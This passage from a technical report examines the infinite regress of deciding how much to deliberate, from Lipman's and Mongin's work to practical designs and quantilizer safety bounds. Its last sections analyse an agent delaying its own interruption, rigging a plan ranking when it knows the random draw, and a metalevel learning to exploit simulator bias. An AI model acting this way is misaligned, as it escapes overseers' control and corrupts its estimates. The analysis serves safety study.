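1. Start with the actions, D₀. Here they are taking the $100 and taking f(1).
2. Represent the agent's uncertainty about these actions.
3. Add every procedure that the agent could use to reduce this uncertainty, such as testing whether the number is prime and then choosing. This gives D₁.
4. Represent the agent's uncertainty about the new procedures. It may not know how much the test costs, or whether its calculator can handle so large a number.
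5. Add every procedure for reducing that uncertainty, such as buying a book of algorithms. This gives D₂, and the steps repeat.

Lipman requires only that adding new options doesn't change how the agent sees the old ones.

The example has no probabilities or costs in Lipman's paper, but some invented ones show why the extra levels matter. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 40% chance that the number is not prime. Taking f(1) is then worth $80, so the agent prefers the $100. A test that settles the question would raise the expected payment to

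0.4 · $200 + 0.6 · $100 = $140

and is therefore worth up to $40. But the agent thinks the test will cost either $10 or $90, with equal chances. That is $50 on average, so it skips the test and takes the $100. Now let the agent find out the price of the test for $3. Half the time it learns that the test is cheap and runs it, which leaves $130 after paying for the test. Otherwise it takes the $100. The expected result is

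0.5 · $130 + 0.5 · $100 − $3 = $112

The best first step is to take the $100 in D₀ and D₁, but to find out the price in D₂. A modeller who stopped at D₁ would predict the wrong behaviour.

A complete description would be one in which these steps add nothing new. Mathematicians call this a fixed point. In symbols, a set of options O is a fixed point if

O = Options(Uncertainty(O))

where Uncertainty(O) is everything the agent is unsure of about the options in O, and Options(...) is every action and procedure available to an agent with that uncertainty. So Lipman's question is whether the sequence D₀, D₁, D₂, … ever reaches a fixed point.

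In Lipman's account, the economist modelling the agent builds the sequence of levels to find out which options the agent has and how it sees them, and then predicts what the agent will do. Lipman does not suppose that the agent itself thinks through infinitely many levels before it acts.

### Why the levels go beyond the whole numbers

Lipman shows that combining D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on for every whole number usually doesn't produce a fixed point. The combined set, D_ω, where ω is the first position after all the whole numbers, is usually still incomplete. For example, a procedure might begin with a computation about the actions, then do one about the first-level procedures, then one about the second-level procedures, and so on through every level. No Dₙ contains this procedure, because it uses computations from higher levels. D_ω contains only what some Dₙ contains, so the procedure is missing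 from D_ω too. Yet the agent can perform each of its computations, so it ought to count among the agent's options.

Capping the number of steps doesn't always ensure that a single level contains the whole procedure. Suppose a computation can return any whole number n. A procedure could run it and then run a computation that first becomes available at level n. This takes only two steps, but no single level contains the whole procedure, because n has no upper limit.

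The gap does close if every computation has finitely many possible results, no procedure runs for more than some fixed number of steps, and no computation draws on more than a fixed finite number of levels. Lipman finds these conditions too strict for a general theory, although he accepts a cap on steps when the agent has a deadline and every computation takes some minimum time. A digital computer with a deadline and limited memory plausibly meets all three conditions, so the whole-number levels are probably enough for most agents that anyone will build.

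For the general case, Lipman continues the sequence past ω. Adding the missing procedures gives level ω + 1, then ω + 2, and later a level that combines all of these. This process ends because one procedure can draw on only a limited number of levels. A procedure specifies what to do after each result, so the number of its possible histories depends on how many different results computations can have. However large that number is, some positions in the sequence are so far along that no procedure has enough branches to draw on levels all the way up to them. At such a position, every procedure the agent could build from the lower levels is already in one of them, so there is nothing new to add and the description is complete.

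The proof needs one restriction, a limit on how many levels a single computation can draw on. Without this limit, the agent would have a separate computation for every set of possible states, and so at least as many procedures as sets of states. Because a collection always has more subsets than members, there would be too few states to represent everything the agent could be unsure of about its procedures, and no fixed point would exist. Lipman considers the restriction mild because the limit can be a very large infinite number.

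Game theory has a similar chain, in which each player has beliefs about the other's beliefs, but there the finite levels suffice. Lipman explains the difference by comparing his model with Mertens and Zamir's (1985). In their model, the probabilities at the finite levels determine the probability for the whole chain of beliefs. In Lipman's, an agent's view of an endless procedure need not follow from its views of the same procedure cut off after ten steps, a hundred steps and so on.

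### What the fixed point leaves open

Once the description is complete, Lipman assumes that the agent chooses the option it perceives as best, though that perception may be badly mistaken. He thinks a modeller has to assume this, since nothing else could explain why an agent would pass over the option it sees as best. Lipman also separates choosing from evaluating, so the agent can always pick an option without computation and needs computation only to pick well. His regress therefore ends with a choice based on the agent's unexamined, gut-level view of the options.

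Lipman's result answers the complaint about completeness but is less help with the complaint that there may be nothing rational to do. Lipman proves that a complete set of options exists and then assumes that the agent takes the best of them, but an infinite set need not have a best member. If the options are worth 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, every option has a better one after it. Lipman's construction does not rule this out, because it places almost no restrictions on how the agent sees its options.

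As Lipman points out, the proof is also nonconstructive, so it doesn't show how to find the complete set of options. It takes the agent's perceptions as given and offers no way of deriving them from the facts of the situation. Lipman expects that step to be hard, because even the order in which a problem lists its options can matter. If an agent has 45,000 strategies and the first is always worse than the second, the agent will probably notice. If the better strategy is instead in row 20,000, the agent may well miss the comparison. A designer who wants to use the model has to know already how the agent's perceptions depend on such details.

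### Mongin's firm

In *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, Mongin (2000) uses the regress to argue that optimizing is sometimes not rational. Even critics of optimization such as Simon had accepted that it is one way of being rational.

Mongin first concedes that an infinite regress is not automatically a fault. In 1949 the philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that intelligent action can't always need prior planning, because the planning would also have to be intelligent and so would need planning of its own. Ryle thought the regress alone refuted the view. Mongin replies with an example from game theory. Players have common knowledge of the rules if each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on forever. This chain is also infinite, but game theorists can restate the idea without referring to infinity. Mongin therefore proposes a test for decisions. A regress is harmless if it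 reaches a level after which the principle's recommendation stays the same, and vicious if it never does.

His test case is a firm, in a model adapted from a more abstract framework that he and Bernard Walliser published in 1988. (Lipman came across the earlier work after finishing his own paper and describes both its approach and its conclusions as quite different from his.) The firm observes the wage e and decides how much to produce. A rule r assigns a decision r(e) to every wage, and U is the firm's profit. At the first level the firm picks the rule that maximizes

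U(e, r(e)), for every wage e

But the firm employs programmers to work out the best level of production, and it pays them the same wage e. Write C₁(e, r) for what rule r costs in programming. At the second level the firm picks, for each wage, the rule that maximizes

U(e, r(e)) − C₁(e, r)

Picking that rule has a cost C₂, which the firm counts only at the third level, and so on. Mongin then assumes that the cost of implementing a rule rises with the number of distinct decisions it includes.

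Suppose the wage is either low or high, and the firm earns the most by hiring 10 workers at the low wage and 6 at the high one. The first-level rule is "hire 10 if the wage is low and 6 if it is high." At the second level, the firm compares rules for each wage separately. When the wage is low, "always hire 10" results in the same number of workers and costs less, because it includes only one decision. When the wage is high, "always hire 6" is better for the same reason. So the firm drops its original rule at both wages.

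The firm's second-level rule is now to use "always hire 10" when the wage is low and "always hire 6" when it is high. This rule also contains two different recommendations, and the second-level calculation did not include the cost of working them out. The firm replaces this rule at the third level, and the same happens at every later level. Mongin shows that the regress doesn't converge at any wage unless the first-level rule was already constant.

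The failure is narrower than it may sound. Two assumptions can be added to Mongin's. The first is that each wage has a single best decision, and the second is that all constant rules cost the same at any given level and wage. The cheapest rule for a given wage is then always a constant one, and the best constant rule is the one that leads to the original decision. The same argument applies at each level, so the firm always hires 10 workers at the low wage and 6 at the high wage, and only the rule keeps changing. This is acceptable for a firm that wants to know how many people to hire, but more awkward for someone writing the firm's software, since the software is the rule. If constant rules differ in cost, the number of workers can change as well.

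The result also depends on how costs enter the model. The wage affects costs at all levels at once, and Mongin notes that the regress would otherwise have a completely different character. He says that other assumptions about costs also prevent convergence, but he does not claim that every plausible assumption does.

### Can a defender of optimization ignore the regress?

Mongin calls the application of a principle reflectively coherent if the principle gives the same advice whether or not the situation is taken to include the way the principle is being applied. He compares a failure of coherence to imposing tolerance by killing the intolerant, which undermines the aim it pursues. The firm's optimization fails this test. Economists and philosophers who discussed the argument with Mongin defended optimization in three ways.

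Some said that the regress is irrelevant to judging a decision principle. Mongin allows that it may not matter to an economist who only wants accurate predictions, but he thinks it must matter when the question is whether optimizing is rational, because incoherence is a good reason to give up a principle in the case at hand.

Others said that people reason through only a few levels, so nobody can tell whether the regress converges. Mongin replies that infinitely many stages could fit into a finite time if each were short enough. This reply is weak for real agents, because every computation on a physical machine takes some minimum time, and if higher levels are typically harder, as Ortega and colleagues hold, the stages get longer. Mongin's other reply is stronger. An economist who says that people optimize up to level n, but doesn't explain their choices above that level, no longer has a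 theory on which people optimize. To keep the theory, the economist has to assume that costs are well defined at the higher levels too, which brings the regress back as a problem for the economist.

The remaining defence was that the regress counts equally against every decision principle. Mongin's counterexample is a routine that optimizes up to some level n and, above that level, always keeps the rule recommended by the level below. This routine settles down by construction. Mongin admits that it may be very inefficient, but it is coherent in a way that full optimization is not.

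Mongin concludes that optimizing can be irrational in some circumstances. He calls this an argument, not an impossibility theorem, and thinks it works only if the burden of proof lies with those who equate optimizing with being rational. His argument bears on the complaint that there may be no rational choice. It doesn't conflict with Lipman's theorem, because the set of options can be complete even though an optimizer who accounts for the resources used in deciding one level at a time keeps revising its rule. In Lipman's model, the agent's perception of each procedure already includes the resources it expects the procedure to use, so no later level has to add them. However, the agent must have those perceptions before it does any thinking.

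A related regress arises from uncertainty about which principle to follow. Someone unsure between two decision theories needs a rule for handling that uncertainty, and may be unsure about the rule too. Trammell (2021) shows that under certain conditions such a hierarchy converges to a definite value for each act in any finite set, and that weaker conditions are enough if the hierarchy continues beyond all the finite levels. One condition is that differences in value have definite sizes. *Metanormative regress* (2024) argues that the regress can stop because at least one norm applies to all agents, so they need no further norm to license it. Neither result concerns how much computation deciding takes, but they represent two familiar responses to a regress, which are to show that the levels converge and to end them with something the agent doesn't have to choose.

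### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad sorts the earlier answers into two families and rejects both. In the first, an action is rational if it results from rational deliberation. He includes Lipman's fixed point and Mongin's search for a level after which the recommendation stays the same. He remarks that, in Mongin's result, a solution exists only for procedures that return the same action whatever the state of the world, and that such procedures are typically irrational because they ignore evidence.

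His main objection is that this family of answers gives the same verdict on a person's thinking and on the resulting action. His example is a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. They treat "$1.00 more than" as "$1.00" and subtract it from $1.10.

Thorstad argues that these people controlled their thinking rationally, even though the thinking itself and the answer were irrational. They take longer over this puzzle and are less confident about it than over similar ones without the trap, so they seem to notice a risk of error. When researchers change the numbers, people tend not to make the mistake. Avoiding every such error would mean overriding every quick judgement with an explicit calculation, which would take far too much effort. A sensible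 policy for overriding quick judgements therefore allows some errors. Anyone who holds that rational control makes the resulting thinking and answer rational can't accept Thorstad's view.

He also objects that a series with levels beyond every whole number seems to have little to do with bounded agents, because the effort of solving each problem rises quickly with its level while the benefits soon shrink. Lipman has a partial answer, since on his account only the modeller goes through the series. But in the finished model, the agent still has a view of every option, including procedures that no one could describe to the agent in a lifetime.

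The second family lowers the standard of rationality. The philosopher Jon Elster proposed that at some level the agent should decide to stop deliberating and act, and that it should do so by satisficing. Thorstad agrees that agents should stop somewhere, but objects that the proposal doesn't explain why stopping is rational, because an agent that acts without deliberating has no guarantee that the result will be satisfactory. Satisficing also requires the agent to set an aspiration level, choose the order in which to examine the options, and decide how to adjust the level when the search goes badly. People often deliberate about all of these.

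Thorstad also thinks the lower standard excuses too much. He takes an example from the philosopher Michael Slote, in which a woman sells her house for a satisfactory price. Unlike Simon's house seller, who couldn't compare offers, she turns down a higher price that would involve no delay or added risk.

### Judging each level by itself

Thorstad's own proposal, which he calls level separation, is to judge actions, ways of deliberating and ways of controlling deliberation separately. At each level, an option is rational if no alternative has a higher expected utility. Satisficing over hotel rooms can therefore be rational even if booking the resulting room is not, because the effort of deciding counts only when comparing ways of choosing a room. He adds that theorists should pay at least as much attention to how people decide as to what they end up doing.

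The standard requires maximizing, but an agent can meet it without calculating maxima, because a rule of thumb can be the best available way to deliberate. The same holds at higher orders of deliberation. Thorstad suggests that the rational choice may be to do no twelfth-order deliberation at all, because it would take too much effort and be too unreliable.

On this view, the regress is not a threat because agents face several separate decision problems rather than one that contains all the others. They face only the problems in which they have real options, which for people probably means the first few levels. Each problem can have a solution even if the solutions don't form a stable whole. Agents also don't need a detailed picture of their own thinking. Thorstad cites the view that people control their deliberation largely by attending to feelings, such as a sense that an answer is wrong.

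Thorstad's account is a good reply to the complaint about fit, and a fair one to the complaint that nothing would be rational to do, except in cases where even a single level has no best option. It meets the demand for a complete description by denying that there has to be one master problem. But much of the difficulty remains for a designer. Thorstad's standard determines which way of thinking is rational even if nobody computes it, but a designer who wants to install that way of thinking has to compute or estimate it, which requires the same comparison of benefits and drawbacks that started the regress.

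The other answers have a similar gap, as the table shows. Elster's proposal appears with Thorstad's criticism taken into account.

| Answer | Complaint it meets | What a designer still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupted deliberation (Ortega and colleagues) | Poor fit: the agent needn't know its own costs | A search that reaches good policies early |
| Fixed point (Lipman) | No complete description | How the agent sees every option before it thinks |
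| Optimizing up to level n, then keeping the rule (Mongin) | No rational choice, in that the advice settles | The level n, and a reason to expect good results there |
| Satisficing at some level (Elster) | Poor fit, but without showing that stopping is rational | The aspiration level, the search order and the way to adjust them |
| Level separation (Thorstad) | Poor fit and, in most cases, no rational choice | The expected utility of each way of thinking |

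None of these answers is a procedure for building an agent. A programmer could accept any of them and still not know whether an agent facing the prime-number bet should run the test, pay $3 to learn what the test costs, or take the $100. The programmer has to settle that by filling in the last column before the agent starts to think.

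## Stopping the regress in a working design

A program on a real machine has finitely many levels, and nothing else in the program checks the top level. The regress therefore always stops in practice, and the designer has to choose where it stops and what to put there. The designer can use a top level that takes so little computation that managing it isn't worthwhile, or optimize the whole program before the agent runs. The designer can also leave the top level unoptimized, or let something outside the agent end its deliberation.

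### A top level with a small fixed cost

Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, divide an agent's time into three parts:

t = t_e + t_m + t_mm

The agent spends the execution time t_e solving the problem itself. It spends the metareasoning time t_m planning how to solve it, for instance by putting the problem into an easier form. The last term, t_mm, is the time it takes to work out how long the other two should be. Horvitz and Breese treat t_mm as a constant, which stops the regress because adding a constant can't change the decision.

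In the simplest case there is no planning, and the agent only has to decide when to stop. Suppose a program is working out a treatment for a patient, and the patient gets worse while it runs. After t_e seconds the answer is worth 1 − e^(−k·t_e), which rises quickly at first and then levels off towards 1. The refinement rate k measures how fast it rises, and each second of delay costs c. The net utility is

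1 − e^(−k·t_e) − c · (t_e + t_mm)

The program should continue as long as another second adds more than c to the value of the answer. The gain per second is k·e^(−k·t_e), and it falls to c when

t_e = ln(k/c) / k

With k = 0.1, a delay penalty of c = 0.04 and t_mm = 0.01 seconds, the best execution time is 9.16 seconds and the net utility is 0.23. If c doubles to 0.08, the best time drops to 2.23 seconds and the net utility to 0.02. When c is at least k, the program should act at once.

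By the same formula, a program that kept to 9.16 seconds of thinking after the cost of delay had doubled would end up with a utility of −0.13, which is worse than the 0 it would get by acting at once. The top level's calculation prevents this mistake and lowers utility by only 0.0008. But the top level has to be quick, because taking 0.27 seconds in the urgent case would use up everything the program gained by thinking.

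Planning makes execution faster, so the agent has to divide its time between the two. Suppose it needs an answer worth 90% of the full value. At k = 0.1 this takes 23 seconds without planning. Now suppose, to pick an easy number, that each second of planning adds another 0.1 to the refinement rate. Leaving out the constant, the total time is

2.30 / (0.1 + 0.1 · t_m) + t_m

Horvitz and Breese show that the agent should plan until one more second of planning saves only one second of execution. Here the agent plans for 3.8 seconds and executes for 4.8, for a total of 8.6 seconds.

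If the agent may also settle for a worse answer, the best split between planning and execution depends on how urgent the problem is. In another of their models, with the constants set to simple values, the answer is worth 1 − 1/((1 + t_m) · t_e). When each second of delay reduces utility by 0.008, the agent should plan for 4 seconds and execute for 5. Its net utility is then 0.89, compared with at most 0.82 without planning. When each second reduces utility by eight times as much, the agent should plan for 1.5 seconds and execute for 2.5, so it spends less time in total and a smaller share of that time planning.

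These formulas are quick to solve because they assume a smooth and known relation between time and quality. Conitzer and Sandholm's hardness results show that such a shortcut is unlikely to exist for metalevel problems in general. In *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources*, Horvitz (1990) admits that designers rarely have such simple descriptions of real problems, but he thinks that a single metalevel that takes little computation is usually enough. He argues that designers can often build a control problem much simpler than the original, covering only a few of its features, such as how fast the answer is improving. In his view, people who worry about the regress tend to assume that controlling a problem must be as hard as solving it. His medical program Protos decides when to stop refining its probabilities and recommend a treatment. It can also run a quick preliminary check that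 lets it act immediately, without the full metalevel analysis.

Horvitz adds that small errors in the metalevel analysis didn't seem to affect control decisions much in the models he built. The treatment example partly supports this. With c = 0.04 and a true k of 0.1, a program that believed k was 0.2 would stop after 8.05 seconds and lose less than 0.003 in net utility. A program that believed k was 0.05 would stop after 4.46 seconds and get a net utility of 0.18 instead of 0.23, a loss of about a fifth.

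He concedes that some combinations of agent and environment could in theory call for very many metalevels, though he suggests that the first few might do nearly as well as all of them. He also points out that an agent with only one metalevel still follows an unstated policy about the level above it, because its designer has decided that metareasoning is worth the computation. Where control decisions do depend on small errors, he recommends studying the higher levels during design.

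### Optimizing the program in advance

Russell and Subramanian put all the optimization into the design phase, when the designer looks for the bounded optimal program for a given machine. The utility function defines the designer's problem, but the program doesn't have to contain it. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any of 2^(2^26) different programs. Nobody knows which of them has the best expected results in tournament chess, so Russell and Subramanian prove their results for a simpler task.

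Their example is a mail-sorting machine that reads the zip code on each letter and has to send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. The designer has several recognition procedures, each with a running time and a quality, its probability of naming the right bin. An agent program is a fixed sequence of these procedures. When the next letter arrives, the machine acts on the recommendation of the highest-quality procedure that has finished.

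The best program depends on what the designer knows about the deadline:

- If the deadline is known, the best program is the single most accurate procedure that finishes in time.
- If there is no deadline but every second has a fixed cost, it is the single procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the cost of its running time.
- If the deadline is uncertain, a sequence can be better than any single procedure.

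For example, suppose three procedures have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds. If the machine runs the fastest procedure and then the middle one, it has a result of quality 0.2 from second 2 and one of quality 0.5 from second 7. The expected quality is

0.5 · 0.2 + 0.3 · 0.5 = 0.25

The most accurate procedure on its own yields only 0.3 · 0.7 = 0.21, and no sequence does better than 0.25.

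Russell and Subramanian give algorithms that find the best sequence, and for several kinds of uncertain deadline these run quickly even with many procedures. They tested the approach in a simulation with 40 neural networks of different speeds. When letters arrived at about six a minute, the best sequence scored about 7% higher than the best single network, with no extra computing power. Its advantage grew as the arrival times became less regular.

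Strict bounded optimality is hard to prove for more complex programs, and the best program may change when the machine gets slightly faster. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program l has this property if there are constants k and n₀ such that

V*(l, kM, n, E) ≥ V*(l′, M, n, E), for every program l′ and every n > n₀

Here E is a set of possible environments, V* is the program's worst result among those of complexity n, and kM is the machine M made k times faster. The program may lose to a rival on the same machine, but in all sufficiently complex environments it does at least as well once its own machine is k times faster. Computer scientists allow the same kind of slack when they ignore constant factors in comparing sorting algorithms. The property is useful as long as k isn't enormous.

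Finding the program also takes computation, and the designer has to decide how long to search. This moves the regress to the designer, who usually has much more time than the agent. The designer or a training process does the search before the first letter arrives, so it is outside the agent's own decisions and can't make the machine late. The same search serves every letter, so an hour of design computation spread over a million letters comes to 3.6 milliseconds per letter.

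Training can do part of the work, as it does for learned metalevel policies. Russell and Subramanian consider a learner that finds one procedure for each running time and estimates its quality. Suppose that each procedure comes within ε of the best possible one for its running time, and that each estimate is off by at most ε_q. The program built from these procedures then falls short of the bounded optimal program by at most

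ε + 2ε_q

The error in the estimates counts twice because the learner may overrate the sequence it picks and underrate the one it rejects. With enough training examples, both errors are small with high probability.

The designer gives up flexibility. The program is the best one only for the environments the designer assumed, so a sequence tuned to six letters a minute may do badly when the mail speeds up. It is also the best only within the class of programs considered, as Hüllermeier and colleagues make explicit in their definition. The mail sorter's sequence, for instance, is the best that can be made from those 40 networks. The learning result applies only to learning that takes place outside the agent. If the agent itself keeps learning, Russell and Subramanian expect that there may be no stable best program, and the agent may have to rewrite itself as it becomes obsolete.

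### Accepting an unoptimized top level

Loui (1989), in *Defeasible Decisions*, sees no need to optimize the top level at all. He treats each analysis of a decision as an argument for an action, which a better argument can defeat. His example is a traveller deciding whether to rent an Alfa Romeo or an economy car, which is worth 2. There is a 40% chance that the traveller's department will pay. Counting only the expense and the pleasure of the drive, the Alfa is worth 10 if the department pays and −1 if it doesn't:

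0.4 · 10 + 0.6 · (−1) = 3.4

This is an argument for the Alfa. A second analysis also considers how the head of the department will react, which lowers the two values to 8 and −4:

0.4 · 8 + 0.6 · (−4) = 0.8

This argument for the economy car defeats the earlier one because it takes more into account. Further analyses could bring in the weather or the opinions of colleagues. When time runs out, the traveller acts on whichever argument is still undefeated. If two arguments conflict and neither defeats the other, the traveller may have to choose by inclination.

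The regress comes up when the traveller asks which considerations to include. Loui imagines phoning the decision theorist Howard Raiffa from the airport for advice. Raiffa asks for all the relevant considerations, but there is no time to list them. He then asks for just the important ones, and the traveller asks how important. One reply is to model the expected utility of leaving considerations out, which starts the regress. The other is to begin with what comes to mind and refine the model later. Loui prefers the second. His proposal allows metareasoning without requiring it, and he says it avoids the regress by "accepting sub-optimality at the highest level".

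Loui's proposal suits problems that have no complete list of considerations, where it is unclear what an optimal analysis would be. It also lets the agent act at any time, but it doesn't guarantee a good choice. If time runs out after the first analysis, the traveller rents the Alfa, although one more consideration would have changed the decision. The outcome depends on which considerations come to mind first. Loui relies on computation done in advance to tell good search strategies from bad ones, so his proposal needs some of the same design work as bounded optimality.

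Loui acknowledges that he has no rules for producing arguments about whether to keep thinking, and he mostly assumes that time runs out. If the agent did find an argument for acting now, it would have to decide whether to spend time looking for a counterargument, and the problem of when to stop would return.

### Deliberation that ends without warning

An agent doesn't have to decide when to stop deliberating if something else stops it. Ortega and colleagues propose an agent that pursues its original utility function until it is interrupted. They describe this as a one-player game of incomplete information, in which Nature chooses a penalty for deliberation and the agent learns the penalty only when its time is up.

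The design works only if the agent has something useful to offer whenever it is interrupted. Horvitz and Breese say that a method should therefore return something of value after any amount of time, improve steadily, lose only a little quality when it loses a little time, and reach the ideal answer if it has long enough. Horvitz calculates the value an intermediate result adds under an uncertain deadline by multiplying its improvement over the earlier result by the probability that the deadline falls after it is ready and before the next result arrives.

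The mail sorter's procedures can serve as an illustration. On its own, the 7-second procedure has an expected quality of 0.21. If it could also report a rough answer of quality 0.2 after 2 seconds, without slowing down, this would add 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.1. But if the machine has to run the separate 2-second procedure to get the rough answer, the accurate one finishes only at second 9. The expected quality is then

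0.7 · 0.2 + 0.1 · 0.7 = 0.21

and the gain is gone. Horvitz makes the same point in general terms: methods that produce intermediate results often have some overhead, so an all-or-nothing method can be better when there is sure to be enough time.

The proposal of Ortega and colleagues leaves open the order in which the agent should search. A construction in Russell and Subramanian suggests an answer. A universal program runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then for 4, 8 and so on. On a machine four times faster, it is never behind a program designed for the actual deadline. If that program has a result at time t on the original machine, the first deadline in the series that is no earlier than t is less than 2t. Each deadline is twice the one before it, so the programs for all deadlines up to and including this one take less than 4t in total on the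 original machine, and the faster machine completes them before t.

With the three mail-sorting procedures, the universal program has nothing to run for the 1-second deadline. It runs the fastest procedure for the 2-second and 4-second deadlines, then the most accurate one for the 8-second deadline. On the faster machine, it reaches quality 0.2 after half a second and 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. The best sequence on the original machine takes 7 seconds to reach 0.5.

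This program copes with any deadline as long as a signal tells it when to act. Without a deadline, it has no way to determine when further thinking stops being worth the time. Russell and Subramanian solve this by giving it an aspiration level that depends on the cost of time, so the designer still has to supply the stopping rule. They don't treat the case of a deadline that passes without a signal, in which the agent is "walking blindfolded towards the utility cliff". A researcher who keeps improving a paper while a competitor may publish first is in this position. Such an agent has to choose for itself when to act, which is again a metalevel decision.

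An agent that ignores the resources its thinking uses also depends on someone else to limit them. In the treatment example with a delay cost of 0.08, a program that ran until it was interrupted after 10 seconds would have a net utility of −0.17. The design also assumes that the agent can't influence the interruption. If it could, it would have a reason to delay it, because more time leads to a higher value of the function it is maximizing.

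### What each design gives up

In Lipman's prime-number bet, with the probabilities and prices added earlier, taking the certain payment is worth $100, running the test without asking its price is worth $90 on average, and asking first is worth $112.

An agent with a fixed top level compares these three first steps in a single calculation. If the calculation costs 10 cents, the agent asks for the price and expects to end up with $111.90, but it does not check whether the calculation was the right one to run.

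A designer who expects many such bets can work out the answer beforehand and give the agent a rule to ask the price and run the test only if it costs less than $40. The agent then expects the full $112, but it can't respond to changes the designer didn't foresee. If the cost of finding out the price rose from $3 to $20, the rule would yield $95, less than the $100 the agent could have taken.

Under Loui's proposal, the agent might first compare the test's average price of $50 with the $40 it would gain from the result, and conclude that it should take the $100. An analysis that includes the option of asking for the price defeats this one, but only if the agent thinks of it in time, so the agent gives up any assurance about the quality of its decision.

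Ortega and colleagues' agent looks for the highest payment without counting what the search costs, so it gives up control over its own spending. It runs the test and ends up with $90 on average, unless something stops it first.

A designer can combine these approaches, for example by optimizing a program in advance and adding a lightweight top-level check for cases the design didn't cover. Optimizing in advance has the strongest guarantees for an agent that faces many similar decisions in a stable environment. A lightweight top level is more useful when urgency varies from case to case and the agent can measure it.

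All four designs make the regress finite and limit how much the agent computes, but none of them makes the optimization weak, because the agent still chooses the best option it finds. In the car-painting example, a plan with guards and spare pink cars has a slightly higher expected utility than painting one car and stopping. An agent with any of these designs will choose that plan if it finds it in time and ranks it first. Less computing time may keep the agent from finding the plan, but better control of computation makes finding it more likely, since the mail sorter got 7% more out of the same hardware that way.

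## Testing whether maximizing over thoughts undoes mild action

Because a maximizing step is as easy to add to an agent's thinking as a mild one, GreaterWrong infers that a satisficer is sure to stay mild only if all its cognitive steps run on fixed, known algorithms that never maximize. A metalevel that always runs the most valuable computation breaks this condition. But the condition is stricter than it needs to be when a quantilizer makes the final choice, because some maximizing at the metalevel is then harmless. How much is harmless depends on what the metalevel controls:

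- **Only the ranking.** The metalevel chooses the computations that rank the plans, and the agent then makes one draw. The quantilizer's guarantee survives.
- **The number of draws.** The metalevel may also reject a draw and make another. The guarantee weakens in proportion to the expected number of draws.
- **The settings.** The metalevel sets the fraction q, the aspiration level or the base distribution. No guarantee remains.

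The bounds for these cases are original to this report, as are the numerical examples unless a source is named. They assume that there is a trusted base distribution γ over plans, that thinking has no effects outside the agent, and that the agent carries out only one plan.

### Choosing only how to rank the plans

The 0.01-quantilizer that paints cars has a metalevel that decides which plans to simulate, in how much detail and for how long, always picking the computation with the highest value. When the metalevel stops, every plan has an estimated utility, and the quantilizer picks a plan at random from the top 1%.

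Write r for the ranking in which the thinking ends. The quantilizer's bound holds for every ranking:

Q(a | r) ≤ γ(a)/q, for every r

The overall probability of plan a is the average of Q(a | r) over the rankings r in which the thinking might end. Each Q(a | r) is at most γ(a)/q, so their average is too, and the density ratio stays at or below 1/q.

This argument doesn't depend on how the metalevel reached r, so it would hold even if an enemy had arranged the ranking to put the most harmful plans on top. The agent also still has good reasons to think. Suppose utilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in the base distribution. An agent that ranks the plans blindly gets 0.5 on average, and one that ranks them perfectly gets 0.995. The density ratio has the same ceiling of 100 for both agents.

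The draw has to be fresh, meaning the agent can't know the random number while it is still ranking plans. Suppose the top group has 100 equally likely plans and the agent knows that the number will select the fortieth. It can then choose computations that rank its favourite plan fortieth, and it will carry out that plan every time.

### Estimates that rise without the plans getting better

The bound limits the harm a bad ranking can do, but it doesn't make the ranking good. A metalevel that selects computations for high estimates may choose ones that raise the estimates without changing the plans.

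Part of this problem arises from selection alone. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes what happens when someone picks the option with the highest estimate. In one of its examples, quoted on the reference page *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all truly worth 0, and each estimate is right on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so a person who picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that amount. Disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart, a finding Smith and Winkler kept when they corrected some of their other figures in 2007. The problem is therefore likely to be worse near the top of a long list of plans, where true values tend to be close together.

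Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with a prior expectation, using standard Bayesian methods. Suppose that the true values of the three options also vary, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest raw estimate now averages 1.20, but the option it belongs to is worth only 0.60 on average. The Bayesian correction here halves every estimate, so the highest corrected estimate averages 0.60, matching the option's average true value.

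A metalevel can add to the bias by choosing when to stop. Suppose a plan's success rate could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability, so the plan is worth 0.5 on average. The agent simulates it once. If the simulation succeeds, the agent stops and records a success rate of 1. If it fails, the agent simulates once more and records the average of the two results. The recorded rate is 1 with probability 1/2, 0.5 with probability 1/6, and 0 with probability 1/3:

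1/2 · 1 + 1/6 · 0.5 + 1/3 · 0 = 0.583

The stopping rule has raised the estimate by 0.083, and the plan is no better. A Bayesian agent would instead record (successes + 1)/(simulations + 2), which gives 2/3, 1/2 and 1/4 in the three cases:

1/2 · 2/3 + 1/6 · 1/2 + 1/3 · 1/4 = 0.5

The Bayesian result follows from how Hay and colleagues define the estimate of an action, which is its expected utility given the results of all the computations so far. This definition rules out inflation because, before any computation, the probability-weighted average of the estimates it might lead to equals the current estimate. If the agent expected a computation to raise its estimate of a plan, it would have to raise the estimate at once. A computation can still raise the expected value of the best plan, but that is a real gain, because the agent can switch plans in response to the result.

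Working agents only approximate these expectations. In the training method of Callaway and colleagues, the metalevel's reward for stopping is the agent's own estimate of how well it will do, not the real outcome. They note that the estimate and the outcome have the same average if the agent's model is unbiased, and that the estimate varies less. If the model is biased, training rewards the metalevel for exploiting the bias.

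Suppose two plans are each truly worth 0.5, but a simulator always returns 0.9 for the second. An agent that trusts the simulator's estimate raises its stopping value from 0.5 to 0.9 by running it. Training would therefore reward the metalevel for running a worthless computation whenever the penalty for running it is below 0.4. This requires only that the reward be based on estimates and that the estimates contain a predictable error the metalevel can exploit, so it can happen even if the metalevel has no hidden goal.

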